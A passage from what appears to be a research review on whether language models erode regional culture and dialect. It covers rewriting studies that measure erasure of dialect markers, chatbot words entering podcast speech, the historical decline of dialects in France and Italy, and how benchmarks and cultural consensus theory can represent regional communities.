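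Random answers are also of little use to someone who asks a single question. A model can instead state the shares, for example that most Belmerians end weddings by midnight but most Uplanders don't. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested how well 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, can estimate such shares. They express accuracy as a number of respondents:

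*r* = average variance of one person's answer / the model's mean squared error

The best model on 961 questions from older surveys had *r* = 23, meaning it was about as accurate as a random sample of 23 people. On 250 new polls, the best *r* was 49. On the surveys of Africa and Latin America, the best *r* was only 13 to 17. Combining all 16 models on the older surveys raised *r* only from 23 to 25, because the models mostly made the same errors. Asking several models is therefore a poor way to recover views that one of them misses.

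The most encouraging result for regions comes from a study of smaller groups. Bang and colleagues used weekly American polls that report results for 20 groups, defined by demographic traits, ideology, party and vote. For a typical group, the strongest model's estimate was as accurate as a poll of 27 group members. Using the national result as the estimate was as accurate as polling 15 members. When the prompt included the national result, the model was as accurate as a poll of 163 members. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a question, adding the national result would reduce the model's typical error from about 9 percentage points to 4.

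The model evidently captured fairly well how the groups differ from the country as a whole, but it needed the national figures. If regions work the same way, national surveys could make a model better at describing regions, as long as it adjusts the national figure for each region instead of just repeating it. This may work less well outside the United States, where the models' information was less accurate to start with.

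### From countries to regions

None of these experiments measured the differences between a country's regions before and after a model was aligned to that country. That comparison is needed to show that country-level alignment flattens regions. The studies of tuning measured differences between countries or distance from national averages. The claim about flattening is therefore an inference, and it is strongest where the prompt doesn't say which region the user comes from.

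Pothugunta and Lalor come closest to an indirect test. They had ten models answer as people from five ethnically mixed countries, such as Malaysia and Peru, and from five more uniform ones, such as Japan and Greece. If telling a model to answer for a country hides the groups within it, the models should overstate agreement more in the mixed countries. The difference was in that direction on 10 of 12 topics, but it was statistically reliable only for happiness and well-being, where the models showed less agreement than real people in both sets of countries. Ethnic groups also don't always correspond to regions. Because the answers came from ten different models, the agreement among them partly reflects how similar the models are.

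A direct test could use the ratio

regional ratio = difference between two regions' average answers in the model / the same difference among real people

The model flattens the difference if the ratio is below 1 and exaggerates it if the ratio is above 1. Researchers could calculate the ratio before and after tuning, with and without the region in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues could estimate it roughly from their existing answers, since their prompts name each person's region, but with 80 people per country, there are few people in each region. For customs, researchers could run a similar before-and-after comparison on the Indian benchmark by Madhusudan and colleagues.

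If the ratio fell only when the prompt left out the region, developers could keep using country-level data and give the model the user's region. If the ratio also fell when the prompt named the region, they would need training data from more people in each region.

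## Whether people's own writing and speech become less varied

A dialect speaker who has a chatbot write her wedding invitation in the standard variety may still write to her sister in dialect. The displacement of dialect would be greater if her letters changed too. Researchers can study writing like the invitation by comparing text before and after a model edits it, but to study the letters they need to know what people write or say without a model's help.

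### What rewriting removes

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts, but its headline figure, a fall of 21 to 50 per cent in the variance of writing complexity, comes from an experiment with only 2,000 of them. In that experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. Each text's complexity score averages five measures, such as the share of different words and the distance between grammatically linked words.

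In the main results, three models each revised two kinds of text under two prompts, one asking for a rephrasing and one for better syntax and grammar. The variance of the scores fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons. It fell most, by half, when Llama rephrased the Reddit stories, but rose by 23 per cent when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

However, a letter in Upland dialect can have the same complexity score as one in the standard variety, so a set of texts could lose all its dialect without its scores becoming less varied.

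Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, counted features of particular varieties directly. They listed 108 markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, such as "do the needful" and the Singaporean particle "lah". Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then rewrote 1,490 emails, posts and news articles under three different prompts, which gave 22,350 outputs. For each text,

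erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers in the output) / markers in the original

The average erasure rate was 10.26 per cent, which probably understates the loss because it seems to count texts without markers as zero. The formula gives no rate for such texts, but the reported averages cover all 1,490 texts, including 539 American ones added for comparison. The texts contain only 624 markers in all, so at least 866 texts have none. When asked to make a text "more professional & grammatically correct", the models removed 53.1 per cent of the markers. They removed 71.5 per cent of markers of politeness and social position, such as "Respected sir", but only 37.1 per cent of distinctive vocabulary.

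The average rate under that prompt ranged from 3.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B to 20.5 per cent for Mistral-7B. Qwen's outputs were also the least similar in meaning to the originals, so its low rate does not clearly make it better at editing. The more markers a model kept, the lower this similarity was, possibly because some outputs contained extra text, such as comments quoting the original, which would preserve the markers and lower the similarity.

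Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" cut the average erasure rate by 29 per cent, from 11.6 to 8.2, so most of the erasure remained. Some of it may be welcome, since a person who asks for correct grammar may want "discuss about" changed to "discuss". Navneet and colleagues had no human participants, so they couldn't ask which changes people wanted. They also treat Indian English as one variety, though they acknowledge that India has several.

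### Writing with suggestions

People don't accept everything a model suggests. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and then write an email asking their boss for leave. About half of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

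With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and the accuracy of a program that guessed the writer's country fell from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent. For the emails alone, which gave writers little reason to mention Indian food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, so the suggestions evidently changed style as well as subject matter.

Texts by writers from the same country also became more alike, by about the same amount in India as in the United States. This is the experiment's closest evidence on regional variation. The Indian participants reported 18 languages, so they probably came from several parts of the country, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't compare regions. Their significance tests also make the results look more certain than they are, because the tests treat each pair of texts as a separate observation even though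 every text belongs to dozens of pairs.

Agarwal and colleagues read the Indian essays for regional detail and report that those written with the model's suggestions lacked regional variations. One person writing unaided about biryani described making it "in Malabar style", named after the coast of Kerala, with nutmeg, and serving it with lemon pickle and a date chutney. A writer with suggestions praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". But this second essay also mentions the biryani of Hyderabad, because the writer typed the city's name and the model completed the sentence with "is also delicious".

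None of this shows how participants wrote later. But a tool may affect people even when they reject its changes. Black Americans interviewed for *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) said that when writing software marked their English as wrong, they felt excluded and began to doubt their own writing.

### Trends in published text

Most of the data that Sourati and colleagues collected, about 778,000 texts, tracks writing over time. They calculated the monthly variance in complexity from 2018 for Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and local news articles from the American site Patch. The variance fell in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

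The abstracts had already been growing more alike, and the trend sped up. The amount of AI-written text predicted later changes in variance for Reddit but not for Patch. The Reddit result is weak evidence, because it involves a delay of up to 20 months when ChatGPT had been out for only 24, and the test had to estimate 41 coefficients from 62 monthly figures. Because the collections include texts written by models, the variance could fall without any change in how people write unaided. Patch covers 488 counties across all 50 states, which would allow a regional comparison, but the researchers didn't make one.

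The change also appears in languages other than English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news from 2020–21 with news from 2023–24. Words that models overuse became 15.1 per cent more common on average, while similar words that they don't overuse became 4.5 per cent less common. The overused words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight.

In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) used 5.65 million scientific papers to study whether writers from different places are converging. They classified a paper as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained words, such as "delve", whose use in that field had at least quadrupled between 2021 and 2024. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted papers from countries where English isn't the main language moved closer to American papers in the same field than unassisted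 papers from those countries did. The effect was strongest where the national language is most distant from English. This may help scientists who used to pay for editing, but Filimonovic and colleagues leave open whether it is inclusion or dependence on a single standard.

### Words people pick up from chatbots

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines podcasts because someone can publish the word "delve" without ever saying it. The July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 episodes, after a program trained on human ratings screened out episodes that sounded scripted.

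To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they took words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and mixed them in proportions that reproduced the ups and downs of "delve" before the release. This mixture is called a synthetic control. If it predicts that "delve" will occur in 50 of every 1,000 episodes and the word occurs in 72, its use is 44 per cent above the prediction. That was the actual gap for science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release. It didn't last:

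| Podcasts | "Delve" 13–18 months after release | In the last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The decline began around mid-2024, as the word was becoming known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models also stopped favouring it, so people may have been avoiding the word or encountering it less often. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common than predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in speech, though the evidence was strong for only 13.

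A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a change in the same direction. It compared 22.1 million words of unscripted podcasts from before and after 2022. Fourteen of 20 words associated with AI became more common, five of them significantly, while the words' synonyms showed no clear trend. The podcasts were about science and technology, and their speakers probably see more AI-generated text than most people do.

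Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot always used the same one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree. The experiment was a single session, so it shows how a habit might start but not whether it persists.

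### From "delve" to dialect

Nearly all the evidence on speech is about what people pick up from models, but displacement requires something to go out of use. A dialect speaker can add "delve", a word from the standard variety, to her vocabulary and still use it in a dialect sentence with her own accent. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in podcasts.

The experiment is more relevant because people tend to use one of its synonyms instead of another. Someone who says "mug" for a picture usually doesn't also say "cup". If Uplanders and Coasters have different words for a dumpling and every chatbot uses the Coast word, Uplanders might come to use it more. But few people feel any loyalty to "cup", whereas a dialect word tells listeners where the speaker is from. People may keep using it for that reason, or use it more once the standard word starts to sound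 like a chatbot. Repeating the experiment with regional synonyms and participants from those regions would test whether people keep their dialect words.

### Schools, migration and broadcasting

Dialects were declining long before language models existed. *French* (Blanc and Kubo, 2023) studies an 1833 law in France that required municipalities with more than 500 inhabitants to build a boys' school and introduced teaching in the national language. An adviser to the minister wrote that each school would be "a colony of French language in a conquered land". Municipalities just above and just below the threshold were otherwise alike, so later differences in their speech are good evidence of the schools' effect.

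The speech data come from a survey of 577 municipalities around 1900, when some villages in the south-west used the French *ciel* for "sky" and others still said *cel* or *ceu*. Blanc and Kubo estimate that state schooling had by then reduced the distance between local speech and French by at least 20 per cent. That took over sixty years of teaching by people whose job was to spread French, whereas ChatGPT has been available for four years.

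Italy's statistics office, Istat, has asked people since the 1980s what they speak at home. According to its report *L'uso della lingua italiana, dei dialetti e delle lingue straniere* (2026), the share who speak only or mainly dialect with their family fell from 32 per cent in 1988 to 9.6 per cent in 2024. Istat's 2017 report of the same title put the share at 14 per cent in 2015. The decline slowed from about 0.7 percentage points a year before 2015 to 0.5 afterwards. Relative to the number of speakers left, however, it sped up from about 3 per cent a year to 4. Neither calculation shows an effect of chatbots, which existed for only the last two of the nine years between 2015 and 2024.

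Family seems to have the most influence on whether young people speak a dialect. Among Italians aged 6 to 24 whose parents both use dialect at home, 60.8 per cent use it too, compared with 3.5 per cent of those whose parents mainly speak Italian. Once parents stop speaking a dialect to their children, chatbots can do little to reduce its use further.

Migration and broadcasting plausibly add to the decline, since people who move between regions need a variety they share with their new neighbours, and national radio and television bring the standard into people's homes. The Italian figures can't separate these causes from schooling. Yakura and colleagues compare chatbots to early broadcasting because a few systems reach a very large audience. Unlike radio, chatbots can also edit people's informal messages, where dialects such as South Tyrolean survive in writing. This is a reason to take the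 risk seriously even if schools have done far more damage so far.

### Models that leave dialect alone, or help with it

The same software could slow the decline. Kou and colleagues found that models can still write dialect features when told to. Blaschke and colleagues surveyed German dialect speakers, and nearly a third expected to use their dialect more if suitable technology existed. An assistant that understood spoken Upland dialect would let an Uplander dictate a message without switching to the standard variety.

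Editing tools could do less harm. Navneet and colleagues marked the distinctive phrases in 200 texts and made the model copy them into its output. This cut the erasure rate by 47 per cent, more than asking the model to preserve the phrases did, and barely changed how well the output kept the original meaning. They also suggest a "keep my phrasing" option. Nobody has shown that such tools increase the use of a dialect, and a badly made one could spread caricatures of it.

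### How to track regions before and after

No study appears to have followed the dialects of one country's regions from before people adopted language models to after. A basic version would compare places where many people use models with places where few do:

effect = change in dialect use where adoption is high − change where adoption is low

Suppose that the share of private messages written in dialect falls from 40 to 30 per cent in Belmerian towns with many chatbot users, and from 50 to 44 per cent in towns with few. The estimated effect of chatbots is the difference between the two changes, −10 − (−6) = −4 percentage points. An estimate based only on the towns with many users would attribute the whole 10-point fall to chatbots.

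Even the four points could mislead, because the towns with many users may already have been losing dialect faster. To check, researchers would need several years of data from before the release. This is a real risk in Italy, because the share of people speaking mainly Italian at home grew by 11.8 points in the South between 2015 and 2024, more than in any other part of the country. Education could also distort the comparison. Only 2.7 per cent of Italian graduates speak mainly dialect at home, against 20 per cent of people who left school after the lower secondary level or earlier. If graduates also use chatbots more, a comparison of users with non-users would find less dialect among the users even if chatbots had no effect. Following the same people over time would help.

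Many of the tools needed to measure regional variation in people's writing already exist. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) describes studies in which word use on Twitter matched the dialect areas linguists had already mapped in the United States. *Variationist* (2024) uses DiatopIt, a collection of Italian social media posts in local varieties, with their locations. It notes that these varieties cross administrative borders, so researchers should draw their areas by dialect where they can. *Wiktionary as a Crowdsourced Lexicon for English Dialects* (2026) found that words listed in Wiktionary can be used to identify varieties of English on social media, though they work better on post titles than on comments.

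*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated the share of complaints to an American consumer regulator that were AI-assisted in each state. The estimates ranged from 2.6 per cent in West Virginia to 29.2 per cent in Arkansas. Some of that range may be noise from small samples, since California and New York, with over 100,000 complaints each, had similar shares of 17.4 and 16.6 per cent.

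The hardest part of studying this is getting writing that people did without a model's help. Social media posts aren't enough on their own, so a study would also need recorded conversations or messages that participants write under supervision. Researchers could randomly assign people within each region to use an assistant that standardizes their writing, one that keeps their dialect, or none, and then record everyone's unaided speech and writing a year later. Istat, Italy's statistics agency, could start more cheaply by adding a question about chatbots to its next language survey, since it already has regional figures for 2015 and 2024.

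## How benchmarks and data can represent smaller communities

In INDICA, the benchmark of Indian customs, five people represented all of South India, which includes Tamil Nadu, Kerala, Karnataka, Telangana and Andhra Pradesh. Researchers who want to represent smaller communities have to decide where one community ends and the next begins, whether to rely on documents or residents, and what to record when residents disagree. These choices limit what a benchmark can show about a model, and most also affect the benchmark's cost.

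### Where to draw the lines

Administrative regions are the easiest units to use because they have official borders, population figures and governments that publish documents. They are also the right unit for law. But a list of regions can leave people out. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues covered the 13 regions of European France in CARTE and omitted Guadeloupe, Martinique, French Guiana, Réunion and Mayotte. They say these overseas regions have distinct languages and cultures and should be covered next.

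Madhusudan and colleagues took INDICA's five regions from earlier Indian research, citing two reviews of blood groups and birth defects. Regions that suit medical statistics may not match how customs, such as wedding gifts, vary across the country.

It makes more sense to group speech by language area than by political borders. But places that share a language can have different laws and schools, so *INCLUDE-2.0* records both the language and the country of each question, giving 127 combinations. Within a country, researchers could similarly record each participant's state and first language.

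Benchmark designers could also start from communities that people recognise as their own. DOSA, which Seth, Ahuja and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether models know the social artifacts of 19 Indian subcultures. Such communities are difficult to sample because they usually have no list of members, and people may disagree about who belongs.

Any single unit researchers choose will hide other differences. Grouping people by region, for example, hides differences in religion and caste. A better solution is to record several traits for each participant and check which ones predict the answers. If Upland villagers serve dumplings at weddings and Upland townspeople serve fish soup, "Upland" is the wrong label for the food, though it may still be right for the orchard. This check requires more than five people per region, since a group of five might include only one from a town.

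### Documents, exams and residents

Documents are easy to use and check. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues preferred verifiable facts to judgements about culture, partly to avoid repeating regional stereotypes. But they warn that their sources cover some regions better than others and may favour dominant accounts over those of minorities. Regional councils also write more about services such as transport than about customs such as what people bring to a funeral.

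*INCLUDE-2.0* mostly uses school and university exams, professional certificates and local licences such as driving tests. Exams are easy to score because they have official answers, but they cover what an authority thinks people should know. Pupils in one region may well sit an exam written in another.

Residents can describe practices that nobody has written down, though some know much more than others. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) describes a study in which the anthropologist James Boster asked Aguaruna people to name each manioc plant as he led them through gardens. Women knew more than men, and women from the same family and neighbourhood gave more similar answers. Five residents chosen at random might include three who have never grown manioc.

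Researchers could instead ask only experts, which makes sense for plant names but less so for what most people do. A priest can describe the correct wedding rite better than a couple who left out half of it, but the couple's version may be more common.

### Four types of regional question

A score for "regional knowledge" can mix several abilities. To separate them, *INCLUDE-2.0* sorts more than 220,000 exam questions into four types. Region-agnostic questions, such as those in mathematics, have the same answer everywhere. The answer to a region-conditional question, such as the voting age, depends on the place. Region-anchored questions are about widely recorded facts specific to one place, such as the date of a major battle, while region-embedded questions cover local facts found mainly in local sources, such as the name of a traditional instrument.

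A model that gets algebra questions wrong in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, probably processes the language poorly. If it fails only on questions whose answers depend on the region, it may be answering for the wrong country. If it can answer a question about a battle but not one about an instrument, its training data probably lacked local sources. Each question has an English translation, so researchers can check whether a model answers correctly in one language but not the other.

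Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 scored an average of 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. On both types, all four did better in the original language than in English, while 18 of the 20 open-weight models did better in English. On 13.6 per cent of these questions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, this share was highest for Ghana and Nigeria, so developers looking for missing knowledge could start there.

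GPT-5.5 assigned the question types, partly by judging whether English reference works reliably record the fact. Human annotators chose the same type 76 per cent of the time. If GPT-5.5 had labelled questions it couldn't answer as region-embedded, its score on those questions should have dropped unusually far, but it dropped by 13.6 points, slightly less than average.

*INCLUDE-2.0* compares languages and countries, but researchers could sort questions about regions in the same way. The question about a gift for new parents is the closest to a region-conditional one. No law fixes its answer, as one does for the voting age, so researchers first have to find out whether people in a region agree on an answer.

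### How cultural consensus theory works

Cultural consensus theory, which Romney and colleagues introduced, treats a questionnaire as an exam with a lost answer key. It recovers the key from the way people agree with one another. People who know a custom will give the same answer, while people who don't will agree only by chance. The theory makes three assumptions:

- The same answer key applies to everyone in the group.
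- People answer independently, without copying one another.
- Each person is equally likely to know the answer to any of the questions.

A person's competence, *D*, is the share of answers they know rather than guess. On yes-or-no questions, two people always match when both know the answer and match half the time otherwise, so

share of matching answers = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂) / 2

which rearranges to

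*D*₁*D*₂ = 2 × share of matching answers − 1

One pair reveals only the product of two competences, but three people form three pairs, which is enough to work out each person's own. Suppose Ada, Bruno and Clara each answer 100 questions about Upland weddings:

| Pair | Matching answers | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Bruno | 77 | 0.54 |
| Ada and Clara | 68 | 0.36 |
| Bruno and Clara | 62 | 0.24 |

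Multiplying the two products that involve Ada and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.6 for Bruno and 0.4 for Clara.

The next step is to estimate the answers, giving more weight to people who know more. Ada knows 90 per cent of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so she is right 95 per cent of the time, which gives her odds of 19 to 1. Bruno's odds are 4 to 1 and Clara's are 7 to 3. If Ada says that the bride enters the orchard first and the other two disagree, a simple vote would go against Ada, but the odds that Ada is right are 19 / (4 × 7/3), or about 2 to 1.

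With more people, there are more pairs than competences to estimate, so researchers can also test whether the group shares one answer key. They break the table of agreement into separate patterns, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. If everyone shares a key, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second (a common rule is at least three times as large), and nobody should have a negative competence.

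Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students and 40 general-knowledge questions with known answers. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' real scores. The method recovered every answer except one, which it got wrong because most students thought the star of *Spartacus* was Burton. Customs are different because shared belief helps make them what they are. If nearly all Uplanders believe that guests should bring bread, that is the custom, though people can still be wrong about what their neighbours actually do.

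The number of people needed depends on how much they know. If average competence is 0.7, nine people give at least a 95 per cent chance of settling a yes-or-no question correctly with 99 per cent confidence. If average competence is 0.5, it takes 23 people. INDICA's five people per region may be too few unless they know the customs very well. However, its questions were open, and matching answers to open questions are less likely to be lucky guesses.

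### When to split a region

A region that fails the test may have no shared beliefs on the topic, rather than two cultures. Romney and colleagues also used data from a Guatemalan town where people had classified 27 diseases. On whether a disease was contagious, the first pattern accounted for 69 per cent of the variance and the second for 8 per cent, so the townspeople clearly shared a set of beliefs. On whether a disease needed a hot or a cold remedy, the figures were 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores. The researchers then tested the other 12 alone, in case they formed a separate culture, but that test also failed (24 and 22 per cent). The townspeople seem to have had no shared system of hot and cold remedies, so dividing them further wouldn't have found one.

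A split is justified if each part passes the test separately and the parts have different answer keys. Imagine that the Uplands consist of a high valley and a low valley, and that researchers question ten people in each. Let *a* be the average product of competences for two people from the same valley, and *b* the figure that the same formula gives for two people from different valleys. Leaving out sampling error, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is

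ratio = (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

If *a* is 0.64 and *b* is 0.48, the ratio is 7, and one set of answers serves both valleys fairly well. If *b* is only 0.16, the ratio is 1.7 and the region fails the test. Under the rule of three, the region fails when agreement between the valleys is less than half of agreement within them.

However, a good overall result can hide a small community, because the result depends on the sample. If 18 of the 20 people come from the low valley and two from the high one, the ratio in the second case rises from 1.7 to about 10, and the region passes the test easily. The test would also give the two high-valley people a competence of about 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the others. It would score them as if they knew little about Upland customs, although they know their own valley's as well as anyone.

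Researchers can avoid overlooking smaller communities by sampling equal numbers of people from each community they suspect is distinct and testing each one separately. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* ran its test on the full sample, then separately on urban and rural participants. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* collected the background information needed to test subgroups among its 392 respondents.

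Another check is to subtract the agreement that people's competences predict from their actual agreement. If people from the same place agree more than predicted, they may form a subgroup. *What makes partnerships work?*, a study of beliefs about why partnerships succeed, used this kind of check and found signs of subgroup differences within a general consensus.

Researchers can identify groups from people's answers instead of guessing the groups in advance. Anders, Alario and Batchelder present software for this in *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*. It might separate fishing families from farmers where the researchers had expected a difference between north and south. Each group may have its own correct answers, which Gürkan and Suchow (2023) call multiple "ground truths" in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*.

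INDICA's existing data could provide a first test of whether its five regions are good units for describing Indian customs. All 25 participants answered all 611 questions, so any two participants can be compared. Of the 300 possible pairs, 50 are from the same region. If those 50 pairs agreed no more than the other 250, the regions would be poor units. The comparison would also use the disputed questions that Madhusudan and colleagues had to drop.

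Researchers can stop dividing a population into finer categories when further division no longer gives the groups different answers. This responds to the common objection that there is always a smaller group, such as the valleys within the Uplands or the villages within those valleys. Researchers need to measure the benefit of a division for the members of each group rather than for the country as a whole. If 2 per cent of Belmerians have entirely different weddings, describing them separately can raise a model's overall accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, but it could change every answer from wrong to right for those people.

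### What the test found in ten models

In August 2026, Pothugunta and Lalor applied cultural consensus theory to ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 120B, Phi-3, two versions of Llama and five of Qwen. Each model answered World Values Survey questions on 12 topics for ten countries, in six wordings, which gave 60 sets of answers per country.

The researchers tested the models' answers and the real respondents' answers separately. The first column below shows how often the two consensus answers matched. The second shows the share of variance that the first pattern accounted for among the models, minus the same share among people, so a positive number means the models agreed with one another more than people did. Each cell gives the figure for ethnically mixed countries first, then the figure for more uniform ones.

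| Topic | Same consensus answer | Extra agreement among models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% / 80% | +16.7 / +17.6 |
| Corruption | 80% / 88% | +22.8 / +12.1 |
| Science and technology | 36% / 48% | +20.2 / +15.0 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% / 36% | −3.1 / −30.5 |

On eight of the 12 topics, the models agreed with one another more than people in both groups of countries did. On religion and corruption, the models mostly identified the human consensus but exaggerated it. On science and technology, they agreed on answers that usually weren't the human consensus. On happiness and well-being, which included questions about going without food or medicine, they agreed less than people did.

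The theory assumes that the sets of answers are independent, but each model produced six of the 60, so some extra agreement is expected. The figures for single topics are also rough, because the corruption, science and well-being topics had only five questions each.

Pothugunta and Lalor's formula for competence ignores minus signs, so a person who consistently disagrees with the majority can score as high as one who agrees. This is a more serious problem for anyone looking for subgroups, because in the original theory negative scores are a sign that the group doesn't share one answer key. A study of regions would need to keep the negative scores.

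The researchers also added the models' answers to the human data and calculated each model's competence as if it were another respondent. This method could also test for regional defaults. Someone could ask a model about "Indian" customs and calculate its competence among North Indians, then among East Indians. A score of 0.8 in the North and 0.4 in the East would show that the model's answers were closer to northern customs, and no one would have to choose a single correct answer first.

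### One answer or a distribution

Consensus theory treats disagreement as a lack of knowledge. Romney and colleagues say the theory isn't suited to personal preferences, which have no shared answer to learn. The 30 in 100 Upland couples who serve fish soup at their weddings do so because they prefer it, not because they misunderstand Upland weddings.

For such questions, a benchmark can record the share of people who give each answer. A simple score is

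overlap = sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the model's share and the people's share

Suppose 70 per cent of couples serve dumplings and 30 per cent serve soup. If models are scored on how closely their answers match these proportions, one that always answers "dumplings" scores 0.7, and one that gives both answers in the right proportions scores 1. A benchmark that accepts only "dumplings" would give the first model full marks and mark the second wrong 30 per cent of the time. Developers who train models to match distributions need data on how common each answer is.

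The drawback is that estimating a distribution takes many more people. When the true share is 70 per cent, the typical error is about 20 percentage points in a sample of five and 5 points in a sample of 100. Single answers therefore make sense for customs that pass the consensus test, and larger samples for a few important questions on which people disagree.

### What finer units cost

INDICA needed 5 × 5 × 611 = 15,275 responses. The table shows what it would take to cover each of India's 28 states and eight union territories:

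| Design | People | Questions per person | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| INDICA, five regions | 25 | 611 | 15,275 |
| 36 units, five people each | 180 | 611 | 109,980 |
| 36 units, nine people each | 324 | 611 | 197,964 |
| 36 units, 100 people each | 3,600 | 611 | 2,199,600 |
| 36 units, five people each, only questions with three or more regional answers | 180 | 79 | 14,220 |
| The same, plus questions with no consensus in any region | 180 | 175 | 31,500 |

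Checking the answers also takes more work as the number of regions grows. Five regions form ten pairs to compare on each question, while 36 units form 630. INDICA's human reviewers overruled GPT-4o's first judgement on 28.9 per cent of the pairs, so a model can't do this work alone. Sorting the answers to each question into groups once would avoid most of the pairwise comparisons.

The most effective way to reduce the number of responses needed is to ask only questions whose answers are likely to differ. The 79 questions on which INDICA found at least three regional answers could be asked in all 36 states and territories with fewer responses than the original study needed. But a question on which Tamils and Keralites disagree may have had no consensus answer for the South, so dropping questions without a regional consensus would lose some of the best evidence of differences between states.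 Adding the 96 questions that had no consensus in any region would raise the total to 31,500 responses, still less than a third of the number needed to ask every question in every state and territory.

A benchmark built this way can't show how much of Indian custom is regional, because its authors chose the questions for the regional differences in their answers. To measure that, they could add 50 questions drawn at random from the remaining 436, which would require 9,000 more responses.

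Language models can help choose benchmark questions. For CARTE, Almeida Carneiro and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rate how specific each question was to its region. A question couldn't get the top score if its answer would be the same for another region. This method is quick, but a model may miss a regional difference that isn't in its training data.

Researchers can also spread the work over more people. If 15 people in each unit each answer a third of the questions, the number of responses stays about the same, but one unusual person has less influence. However, two people then have only about 68 questions in common, which makes the consensus test less precise.

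### Who writes the questions and who keeps the answers

Residents can answer every question in a benchmark without having any say in its topics. Madhusudan and colleagues based INDICA's topics on a standard anthropological catalogue but left out the categories for marriage and family, which they suggest adding later. If a panel of residents had chosen the topics, they might well have put weddings first.

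DOSA was an early example of a community-led dataset. *INCLUDE-2.0*, from 2026, involved communities on a larger scale. Native speakers and regional associations helped collect the exams, and two networks, Masakhane and SomosNLP, helped find contributors. The dataset covers 32 African languages and 14 languages of India. But exam boards had written the questions, so the contributors had more control over the collection than over its content.

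Quality filters can remove material that a community has collected. Developers' filters often remove dialect and unusual spelling from training data, and benchmarks are filtered too. The CARTE benchmark includes 220 questions about regional varieties of French. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues had a model screen the draft questions for correct grammar, natural wording and fit with the region before people reviewed them. A model trained mostly on standard French can flag a regional construction as a mistake.

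A later stage of CARTE had a similar risk. Reviewers removed some questions that nearly every model had failed, often because sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible. That is reasonable for statistics, but a question about a custom may have two defensible answers because a smaller community does things differently. Speakers of the variety should review whatever a filter rejects, and developers should not filter collections that a community has already checked.

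Finer labels can also become stereotypes and lead people to treat an Upland wedding with fish soup as inauthentic. Madhusudan and colleagues describe their answers as a snapshot from 2025. Dataset creators can remind users of this by including the date, the number of people asked and the minority answers with every entry. For example, "Seven of ten couples asked in 2025 served dumplings" is harder to mistake for a rule than "Upland wedding food: dumplings".

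INDICA's participants gave informed consent, received fair pay and could withdraw, but they could consent only for themselves. Five Uplanders may be happy to describe a ceremony that their neighbours would rather keep private, and once the description is public, anyone can copy it into training data. Before publication, a local association could review the questions and remove any that the community doesn't want to share.

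The association could also keep the answers private and mark models itself. Developers would send in a model's replies and receive a score. This would keep the answers out of training data and make the test harder to cheat on. But models couldn't learn the customs from the private answers, and outsiders couldn't check the marking. The association could choose some of the answers to publish for training and checking.
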